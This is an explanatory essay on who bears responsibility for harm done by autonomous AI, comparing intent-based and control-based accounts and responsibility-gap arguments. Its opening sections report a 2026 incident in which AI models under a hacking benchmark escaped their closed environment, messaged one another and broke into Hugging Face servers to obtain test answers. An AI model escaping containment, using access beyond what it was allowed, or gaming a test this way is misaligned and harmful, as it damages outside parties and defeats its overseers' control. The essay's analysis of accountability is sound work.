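# Who is responsible for what an autonomous AI system does: accounts based on intent and accounts based on control

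## What it means to be responsible for an AI system's act

Responsibility for AI is the question of who has to answer for the harm an AI system causes. It could be the people who built the system, the people who deployed it, the person watching it, or perhaps nobody. People have long asked this question about machines, but AI agents have made it harder to answer. An agent pursues a goal through many steps and tools without a person approving each one, so it can do damage that no one ordered. In July 2026, for example, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

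### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its newest models were at hacking. In each task, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company ran the test in a closed environment without direct internet access, mainly on a research model it never planned to release, but also on the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 898 tasks were very hard, and some may have had no solution. Before July, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways onto the internet, exchanged messages with one another and looked for the answers elsewhere. Within days they were running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they took some private data.

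Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own systems raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the intrusion a day later. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that the company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

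In that first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on this test. When staff later ran the current version on the records, they found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those earlier signs meant, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".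 METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, also on 26 August.

### Who is in the chain

Almost every case involves four roles. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to use in an organisation or a product, the operator runs or supervises it at the time, and the user gives it tasks or relies on what it produces. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a minor case in which different parties held these roles. New York City offered a chatbot to help people start businesses, and it wrongly told them that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. The city was the deployer and the business owners were the users, and nobody at City Hall had written the advice.

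In the July incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator, and there was no outside user. That makes the case simpler than most, but only at the level of companies. Within OpenAI, some people designed the test, others decided which safeguards to leave off, one team noticed something odd in May, and another handled the incident in July.

### Four senses of "responsible"

A legal advocacy group that sued OpenAI in September 2026 argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This claim can mean at least four things, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

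*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of an outcome, even if only one of several. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for this by asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Both a person and a storm can meet this test.

*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. These should be clear, suit the situation, be achievable with the means the person has, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A rule that the driver of an automated car must take over instantly is a bad assignment because the driver lacks the means to follow it.

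*Liability* is exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay compensation.

*Moral responsibility* has two layers. An outcome is attributable to someone if it came from their voluntary choice, so that others may fairly ask for their reasons. Many philosophers call this answerability. The person is blameworthy only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

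Porter and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented accident at sea. An operator on shore remotely controls a crewless cargo ship. The operator foresees a collision with a crewed ship, but the connection drops before any command goes out, and the cargo ship switches to its own AI collision-avoidance system. It is raining hard, poor maintenance has left salt on the camera lenses, and the system fails to classify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the rules of the sea. By the time they see that it will not, it is too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

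Many causes are easy to identify here: the communications company whose link failed, the owner who neglected the cameras, the manufacturer that judged the ship safe, and the AI system. Considering their roles rules out few of them, since Porter and colleagues assume that the operator and all of these companies had legal duties to prevent their part in the chain of events. Liability may then fall on whichever party is easiest to prove a case against. Tracing the AI system's failure back to one firm's decision could be extremely complicated, so a lawyer for the families might prefer to sue over the cameras.

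The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a command over a dead link, because sending it was impossible. But if the operator could have warned the other ship by some other means and did not, the operator is morally responsible for at least part of the outcome, even though the AI system was steering. The AI system was a cause of the deaths and failed to perform its task. Porter and colleagues attribute no more responsibility to it than that, on the ground that a machine cannot choose not to act as it does.

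### Cause, foresight and control

Most of the dispute about AI concerns moral responsibility, and in particular what a person must have done, known and been able to do to be morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues use nearly the same list and call the last condition control.

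The causal condition is hard to apply in computing because so many people contribute to one outcome. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and perhaps none of them would have killed anyone alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It makes the responsible people hard to identify, but it doesn't mean that no one is responsible.

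Foresight is a more flexible requirement, because ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known better, and what they could have known depends on the experience of their field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than expected. Few people would accept that excuse today. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026), an attorney similarly says that after several hacks by AI agents, no company can still claim to be surprised.

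Responsibility also depends on how precisely the harm has to be foreseen. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough. The owner of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit a cyclist, but does know that such accidents happen. By that standard, responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face would depend mainly on whether OpenAI staff should have expected models with strong hacking skills and few safeguards to hack something outside the test. It would matter little that nobody there could have predicted the specific target.

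Of the conditions for responsibility, philosophers disagree most about control, partly because the word has two meanings. It can mean that a person was free to choose whether to start something, or that the person could still steer or stop it once it had started. Those who believe that AI leaves nobody responsible usually mean the second. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that responsibility doesn't require this second kind of control. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but they hold the driver responsible because he knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive.

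The example shows that losing control halfway is not an excuse by itself. It gives weaker support to the claim that control is unnecessary for responsibility, because the driver had plenty of control before getting into the car.

### The legal ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers grade fault by *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", which is the state of mind that a crime requires. American federal statutes contain no uniform definitions of these states of mind, as Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, explains, and courts often look for guidance to the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962 that many states have used in revising their own criminal law. The Code defines four levels. The US Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Borden v. United States* ranks them in the same order, from most to least culpable. Strict liability comes below all four, because it requires no guilty state of mind. The owner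 of the ship with the neglected cameras could stand on any of the rungs:

| Level | What it requires | The shipowner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to cause the result | Leaves the cameras dirty in order to cause a collision |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Wants only to save money, but knows that a collision is practically certain |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read that the cameras are failing and sends the ship out anyway |
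| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk when one should have | Never has the cameras checked |
| Strict liability | No particular state of mind | Had the cameras checked, and they failed all the same |

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires the lapse to be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Civil courts, which compensate rather than punish, require less. In an ordinary negligence claim in a common-law country, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers.

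Strict liability is common in civil claims over defective products. In criminal law it mostly applies to what Foster calls "public welfare" or regulatory offences. Some strict liability offences still allow a defence. Porter and colleagues cite a British shipping regulation under which the owner of a ship that breaks the collision rules can commit an offence regardless of their state of mind, but can avoid liability by showing that they took all reasonable precautions.

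The evidence that a court needs depends on the standard of liability. The most demanding standards require it to establish what somebody wanted or knew. Negligence, as Foster notes, is hardly a mental state at all, because it depends on what a person ought to have noticed. Under strict liability, the court looks at what happened and at who owned, made or ran the thing that caused it.

### Two accounts

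Two broad answers to the question of responsibility for AI correspond roughly to the two ends of that ladder.

On an *intent-based account*, responsibility for a system's act depends on the purposes, knowledge or attitudes of the people who designed or used it. Someone who did not intend the harm, know of it or disregard the danger is not to blame, however much control they had over the system.

On a *control-based account*, anyone who had the power to guide, limit or stop the act, and could have used it, is responsible for the result, whatever they intended.

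An intent-based inquiry into the July incident favors OpenAI at first, because the company wanted to measure hacking skill and even the victim's chief executive saw no malice. The inquiry then has to consider recklessness, which depends on what the people who left the safeguards off expected and who understood the signs from May. Recklessness may be hard to establish because many people inside the company were involved. If those who saw the signs had no say over the test, and those who restarted it did not understand the signs, perhaps no single person both knew of the danger and chose to go ahead. Blame could then be slight, or hard to place on anyone.

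An inquiry into control leads to OpenAI much sooner than an inquiry into intent. The company built the models, chose the test conditions and could stop the test, as it began to do on 19 July. It later found that the instructions and software around its public product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. None of this depends on what any employee intended. OpenAI's defenders could reply that for eleven days nobody at the company knew the agents had got out again, and that the power to stop something is of little use to people who don't know it is happening. But OpenAI already had monitoring software that it could have switched on, which weakens this reply.

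The two answers would differ more if nobody had noticed anything in May, because the intent-based case against OpenAI would lose much of its best evidence while the control-based case would hardly change.

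## The argument that sometimes nobody is responsible

Accounts based on intent and accounts based on control may assign responsibility to different people, but they usually assign it to someone. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does. Most later philosophy on the subject either builds on that argument or disputes one of its premises.

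### Matthias's argument

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its own settings since it was installed, so no one at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The general argument runs like this:

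1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while it is in use.
3. Its makers and operators can therefore neither foresee nor control what it does on a particular occasion.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, nobody is responsible.
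6. This is a serious problem for morality and the law.

Matthias more or less takes premise 4 for granted, because his subject is the human side of the relationship. He also thinks society cannot avoid the problem by giving up learning machines, since simpler machines could not handle tasks such as exploring planets or controlling traffic.

Matthias believes that whoever controls an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does, and that the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. But nobody can write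 a manual for a machine whose behaviour depends on what it will learn later.

Programmers used to write every line of a machine's instructions and could find and fix their own mistakes. They cannot read what a neural network has learned, so they can only test it from outside. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. It also has to make errors, because it learns by trial and error. A human supervisor often cannot solve the problem, since people want these machines where no expert is available or no human could keep up.

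Later writers put less weight on learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that a system can also be hard to predict because it is opaque or complex, or because many people and organisations contribute to it. The argument therefore still applies to an AI model that has stopped learning but can behave in ways its makers did not predict.

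Premise 1 is easier to dispute. Matthias admits that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. They might know, for instance, that 97% of their elevators will run close to their best. He thinks this does not help decide who is responsible for one bad delay. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". Yet people who do risky things are still held responsible, even though they usually know only the odds. If foreseeing the kind of accident is enough for responsibility, as Lauwaert and Oimann argue, then premise 1 is too strict, and the manufacturer is not excused because it could not foresee the particular delay.

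### When an absence is a gap

Matthias describes a harm that nobody is responsible for and that troubles no one. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame, and society bears the cost. A lack of responsibility is therefore not enough to create a responsibility gap.

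*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign to people and how much there should be according to robust intuitions. If a storm destroys a house although everyone took all reasonable precautions, the owner may want to blame someone, but there is no gap because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be responsible.

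On this definition, there can be a responsibility gap even when some people are responsible for parts of a disaster, because their combined responsibility seems too small for what happened. Da Silva cites a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose fault seemed to match the scale of the disaster.

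Gaps in responsibility may also arise without any machine. Suppose a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question. Every question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts pay, and an employee who feels wronged will find no member whose own answers supported the cut.

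The definition also shows that Matthias's argument needs a stronger example, with a harm for which it seems someone must be morally responsible. Premises 1 to 4 might all be true of the elevator, but few people feel strongly that someone must be morally responsible for a missed meeting.

### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft controlled by advanced AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers charging the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejects all three options.

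He accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it takes on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices, he argues, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

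Neither point both clears the programmers and leaves nobody responsible. The warning only shifts responsibility to the army. The comparison with parents is weak. Parents stop being responsible for their grown children largely because the children can be held responsible themselves, and Sparrow thinks the machine can't be.

The officer is a more natural choice. An officer who orders long-range shelling knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow agrees that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if its autonomy only meant that it was unpredictable. But he thinks that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and that its orders influence but don't determine what it does. The officer would then be blamed for a decision they didn't make.

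Sparrow concedes that the sense in which such a machine "could" choose differently remains somewhat mysterious. This is the weakest step in his argument, because without it the comparison with artillery stands. Several replies concentrate on the officer:

- Johannes Himmelreich, whose view Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, summarise, argues that even an officer who cannot control a particular harm can control the risk of it, and that this is control enough. He rejects premise 1, which demands control of the behaviour itself.
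- Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, and looks for the responsible people throughout the military chain of command.
- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept in advance for whatever the robots do. They too reject premise 1, because accepting responsibility would take the place of control.

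Da Silva reports an objection to similar proposals that also applies to the blank check proposal. If the commander is already blameworthy, there is no responsibility gap to fill, and if not, it is unclear how volunteering to take responsibility could change that.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. The army could dock its wages or destroy it, but neither would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. He doubts that any machine ever will. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine to war. For present systems, this is the most convincing of the three rejections. It doesn't depend entirely on suffering, since a machine's inability to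 choose otherwise, which Porter and colleagues stress, is another reason not to hold it responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) notes that Christian List rejects premise 4 for some possible AI systems, which he would treat much like corporations.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do. A critic could use the comparison against him, because the adults who give children guns seem obviously responsible for a great deal. Sparrow could answer that they are responsible for recruiting the children, a different wrong from each killing that follows. Much of the dispute about AI depends on whether people who knowingly create a danger are responsible only for creating it, or also for the harm that results.

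Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because killing people without that accountability treats them "like vermin". An army with autonomous weapons must either break that rule or unfairly punish an officer. He thinks requiring a human to approve every strike would only postpone the problem, because combat will become too fast for people and enemies will attack the communication links.

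### Four gaps and a wish for revenge

Matthias and Sparrow write mostly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also leave other kinds of responsibility unfilled, and distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system arrived at the diagnosis |
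| Public accountability | Officials who can justify a decision to the public | Contractors cannot or will not explain mistakes in the software that some US states use to allocate welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that reducing her product's harm to privacy is not her job |

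The first gap is the one Matthias argues for. The other three can exist even if his argument fails. The manager in the last example may well be blameworthy, because she should have known better. A failure of active responsibility can therefore be a reason to think there is no gap in culpability.

Da Silva doubts that the four problems should be grouped together, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Software that explains its decisions would help officials justify them to the public, but there might still be nobody to blame for a wrong decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply, in effect, that the problems are connected and that people who address only one will misunderstand the rest. Both views can be right, because the problems may share causes and still need different remedies.

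Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, identifies another gap, which starts from psychology. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots spread, they will cause more of the harm, but they are unlikely to be fit subjects for blame. The desire for retribution will then have no proper target, and one danger is that people will find a scapegoat. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than the gaps in legal liability that earlier writers had discussed. A manufacturer that has done nothing wrong can still pay compensation, but it cannot deserve punishment.

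A retribution gap is not quite a gap in Da Silva's sense, because people may want to punish someone even when moral theory has assigned the right amount of responsibility, which could be none. The desire to punish is a social problem whether or not the assignment is right, but it is weak evidence that anyone ought to be responsible.

### What would be so bad about a gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist but asks when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. In one of his examples, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. She cannot predict or control what it does next, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame. So is someone who knows that the risk is high and goes ahead anyway, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people.

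Königs concludes that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. This counts against premise 1, because people who can neither foresee nor control what a machine does may still be to blame for the harm it causes if they prepared or released it carelessly. It also means that defenders of gaps have to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks they have not done so.

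But Königs mainly disputes premise 6, the claim that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. Sparrow, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, fear that people will have less reason to be careful if nobody is responsible. Königs answers that careless people could still face blame, compensation claims and punishment, so they would still have an incentive to take care.

That answer works only if people can tell what counts as taking care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against philosophers who compare AI failures to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing over what reasonable care with AI would be. This difficulty is real, but it differs from the one Matthias described. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, however autonomous the models were, one can ask whether it was careless to test their hacking skills without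 the available monitoring.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument about war. The usual rules for fighting justly require armies not to target civilians, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. An army can obey or break all three whether or not anyone is responsible for a weapon's actions. Königs suggests that a government could show respect for the dead by building monuments, or show more respect by using autonomous weapons if they killed fewer civilians. The second suggestion is much better. Sparrow also believes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and a monument would not give them that information.

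Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers no one. The dispute is largely about what "responsibility gap" means, since Königs accepts that some philosophers define gaps as problematic and says that on their definition he would deny that gaps exist.

Danaher goes further in his 2022 article and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, in his sense, because every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a doctor has time to save only one of two patients. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person moves the distress to them. Present machines don't feel distress, so delegating to them could spare everyone, provided that nobody insists on finding a human to blame.

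Danaher requires that the system be reliable and take account of the competing moral claims, and that people keep making enough hard choices themselves to stay good at making them. He also considers a strong objection by Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that if hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget between treatments, they remain responsible when they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the tragic choice and may be entirely justified. He adds that nobody should have been blamed for a truly tragic choice in the first place.

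The last reply defends Danaher's view but makes it less surprising. If a human would deserve no blame for the same choice, then the machine has not removed any responsibility that ought to exist. By Da Silva's definition, there may be no gap, only a mistaken demand for blame. Danaher rejects premise 6 only for these cases, and his argument does not excuse a company whose system does harm because it was poorly tested. He acknowledges that companies might present ordinary decisions as tragic ones to avoid responsibility.

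### An older quarrel

Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps, whatever the choice. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about control gaps, in which people lack the control over a machine that they ought to have. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard makes a similar two-part argument about blame, holding that if no human or machine is a fitting target, the demand for one is misplaced. Others think that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people.

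These arguments accept that nobody may be responsible for some harms, but reject the intuition that somebody should be. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much weight such intuitions deserve. Oimann and Tollon trace this disagreement to one that the philosopher Peter Strawson started in 1962. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and blame is correct only if it fits those facts. On the other, which many philosophers attribute to Strawson, people are responsible because of the practice of holding one another responsible, which includes feeling resentment and gratitude.

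Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by this distinction. Sparrow and Heather Roff hold the first view and believe in gaps. Himmelreich and two others also hold the first view but doubt that AI creates gaps, because they think humans still have the relevant capacities. The two who hold the second view, Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, see no gap, because they think practices can adapt.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because Oimann and Tollon classify authors partly by whether they use words such as "control" and "autonomy", and concede that those ideas also have a place in theories of the second kind. Their diagnosis still explains why the two sides engage so little with each other's arguments. A philosopher who thinks responsibility requires control will not be persuaded by the argument that society could learn to blame someone else.

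Each view also has a problem. If practice alone determined who is responsible, young children would become responsible as soon as enough adults blamed them. Defenders of the second view usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but then they have to explain what makes it fitting without appealing to control. Defenders of the first view have to explain why strong and widespread reactions should have no bearing on who is responsible. Psychologists have found, for example, that people are often willing to blame robots. Defenders of the second view might treat this as evidence about whether robots are responsible, while defenders of the first would say it only shows how people react.

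## The case for tracing responsibility to intentions

Under an intent-based account, responsibility depends on what the people around the machine were trying to achieve, what they knew, and how much they cared about anyone it might hurt. Arguments for a responsibility gap focus instead on the moment when the machine does something nobody expected. Matthias's elevator may have surprised its makers, but people still decided to make it learn and to sell it.

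### Why intentions matter to blame

Peter Strawson observed that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but people resent contempt in a way they do not resent accidents. Many philosophers conclude that blame responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, malice or indifference that their conduct shows towards others.

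In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff gives a further reason to put intentions first. Intentions give people's actions their direction, so what they set out to do is most fully their own doing. He also argues that an intention can change the harm itself. A murder victim and a person who dies of disease both lose their lives, but the murder victim also suffers an attack by someone else.

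Before judging a person's intention, one has to say what the person was doing. This is difficult because, as Anscombe (1957) pointed out in *Intention*, a single action has many true descriptions, and a person may know some of them and not others. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. Her test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. If he replies that he didn't know he was sawing Smith's plank, he was not sawing Smith's plank intentionally, although he was sawing intentionally. Likewise, engineers who train a model on a company's hiring records may be building a system that prefers men. They are training it intentionally, but they are not discriminating intentionally unless they at least know about the bias.

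Even knowing that an act will cause harm may not be enough to make the harm intentional. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping drinking water into a house. Someone who wants to kill the political leaders living there has poisoned the source and told him so. If the man pumps in order to help with the plan, he is poisoning them intentionally. But if he says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, Anscombe thinks this answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional.

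Someone who releases a dangerous AI system without caring whether it harms people is obviously to blame for the harm, even if he did not intend it. An account that considered only purposes would not hold him responsible, nor would it hold responsible an employee who knowingly helps to build something dangerous because it is their job. A defensible account based on intent must therefore also consider knowledge and indifference.

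### Intended and foreseen harm

Duff separates what people intend from what they do intentionally. On his test, people intend an effect if they act in order to bring it about, so that their action at least partly fails without it. He applies the test to Barrett, who tried to free some friends by blowing up a prison wall and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett did not intend the deaths, because his plan would have worked just as well if nobody had died. But if he was certain that the bomb would kill, Duff would say that he killed his victims intentionally. Their deaths were a reason not to set off the bomb, and he has to answer for going ahead anyway.

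People do not have to answer for every effect of their actions that they foresee. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows they will leave footprints, but they have nothing to justify unless there is a reason to keep the snow smooth.

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) also distinguishes intended from foreseen harm. A doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller, knowing it may well kill them, is doing something very different from a doctor who gives it to kill them. But Anscombe insists that people intend the means they choose as well as the end they want. They cannot change this by making "a little speech" to themselves about what they really mean to do.

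Her point rules out one excuse a technology company might try. Suppose a company decides to get people to spend more time on its app by making them anxious whenever they put it down. It cannot say that it intended only the extra time, because it chose the anxiety as a means. If the anxiety were instead an unwanted by-product, the company would not have intended it, and its blame would depend on what it knew.

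Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between intending harm and knowingly causing it should affect blame. Duff describes a consequentialist view, on which actions matter for their results and responsibility for harm depends on knowledge and control, so it makes no difference whether someone wanted the harm or merely knew it would happen. Against this, he develops a view on which intended harm is an attack on the victim, while knowingly causing harm as a side effect shows utter indifference to them, which he thinks can be just as blameworthy. This matters for AI because few companies want to hurt anyone, and the usual complaint against them is that they didn't care enough.

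### Purposes built into machines

In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson argues that nobody can understand what a machine does without considering the purposes of the people who made and used it. Designers make a system respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users use it for their own purposes. She therefore describes every action with a computer as the joint product of designer, artefact and user. In her view, the system is neither a moral agent nor morally neutral.

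One of her examples is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so it would be a mistake to treat the death like one caused by a falling rock.

Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them. It learns from each attempt, and eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Matthias would see the beginnings of a responsibility gap. She replies that the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and that releasing something you do not understand is itself risky behaviour.

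The reply is convincing for this program, but both of her examples involve machines whose makers wanted them to do damage. Intentions also explain why a hospital's scheduling software exists and what it is for, but they don't make its programmers blameworthy for every mistake it makes. Her argument shows where to look for responsible people, but to show that they are to blame, she has to rely on the risk they took.

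People also answer for the tools they use, even when the tool is a simple agent. A police dog pursues goals and makes decisions, but if it bites a bystander, the people who trained and used it answer for the bite. One can treat AI systems the same way. Their makers must train them properly for the job, keep them controllable and warn buyers about the dangers, and their users must not use them where the risk is too high. Since makers have much more control over an AI system than breeders have over a dog, they should meet stricter standards.

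A rival view is that people and AI systems act together. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work, and perhaps a driver is responsible in the same way for what an automated car does. But acting together requires a shared intention. Two friends on a walk each intend to walk together, whereas a passenger only intends to use the car to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about what they do together.

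Treating AI systems as instruments also offers an answer to Matthias. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless. If a car is reliable and everyone involved has taken proper care, a crash is an accident and nobody should expect to find a culprit. This answer has the same difficulty as the comparison with a collapsed bridge, because people have not yet settled what proper care with AI involves.

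### Where machine learning contains intentions

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the scientific journal *PNAS* on 30 October 2026, Martin Hilbert tries to trace responsibility through the engineering of AI systems. He starts from the difference between ordinary programming, in which people write the steps a computer follows, and machine learning, in which they supply data and a goal and the computer works out the steps. The goal takes the form of an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, and training cannot begin without one.

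Hilbert argues that people set the goal in every kind of machine learning, including the kind that engineers call "unsupervised". Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word, and then usually to produce answers that human raters prefer. DeepMind chose the reward when it trained a system to play Atari games, although the system surprised people by discovering for itself the strategy of boring a tunnel.

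The objective is the first of five layers at which Hilbert finds human decisions:

| Layer | Who makes the decisions | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investors and developers | What the system should optimise |
| Training and alignment | Developers | Which data, design and feedback will shape its behaviour |
| Deployment | Providers and deployers | Its purpose, audience, standing instructions and safeguards |
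| User interaction | Users | What to ask for, including any deliberate misuse |
| Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it |

Hilbert divides responsibility by asking how specific each party's intention was. A manufacturer that puts the same number on every side of a die knows what people will roll, while one that makes a fair die chooses only the possible results and their odds. If a rare streak of identical rolls would cause damage, a clear warning might be enough to pass responsibility to the person rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chooses the process that makes some words likelier than others, but not the words that a particular user receives.

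He then asks three questions at each layer. Was this party's conduct intentional, and under what description? Did it cause the harm, and was that kind of harm foreseeable? What share of the responsibility should the party bear? To answer them, he uses criminal law's scale of culpability, which runs from purpose down to negligence, and a civil version that ends in strict liability.

In one example, a user mentions a school shooting to a chatbot that can search the web, then asks for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops, and the chatbot raises no alarm. Hilbert holds the company that designed the chat service without safeguards and cut its memory between messages more responsible than the developer of the underlying model. Another example is a Character.AI chatbot that lawyers for a bereaved family link to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. People decided to make the chatbot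 intimate, keep it in character, and offer it to vulnerable users without adequate safeguards, although nobody gave it the goal of encouraging suicide.

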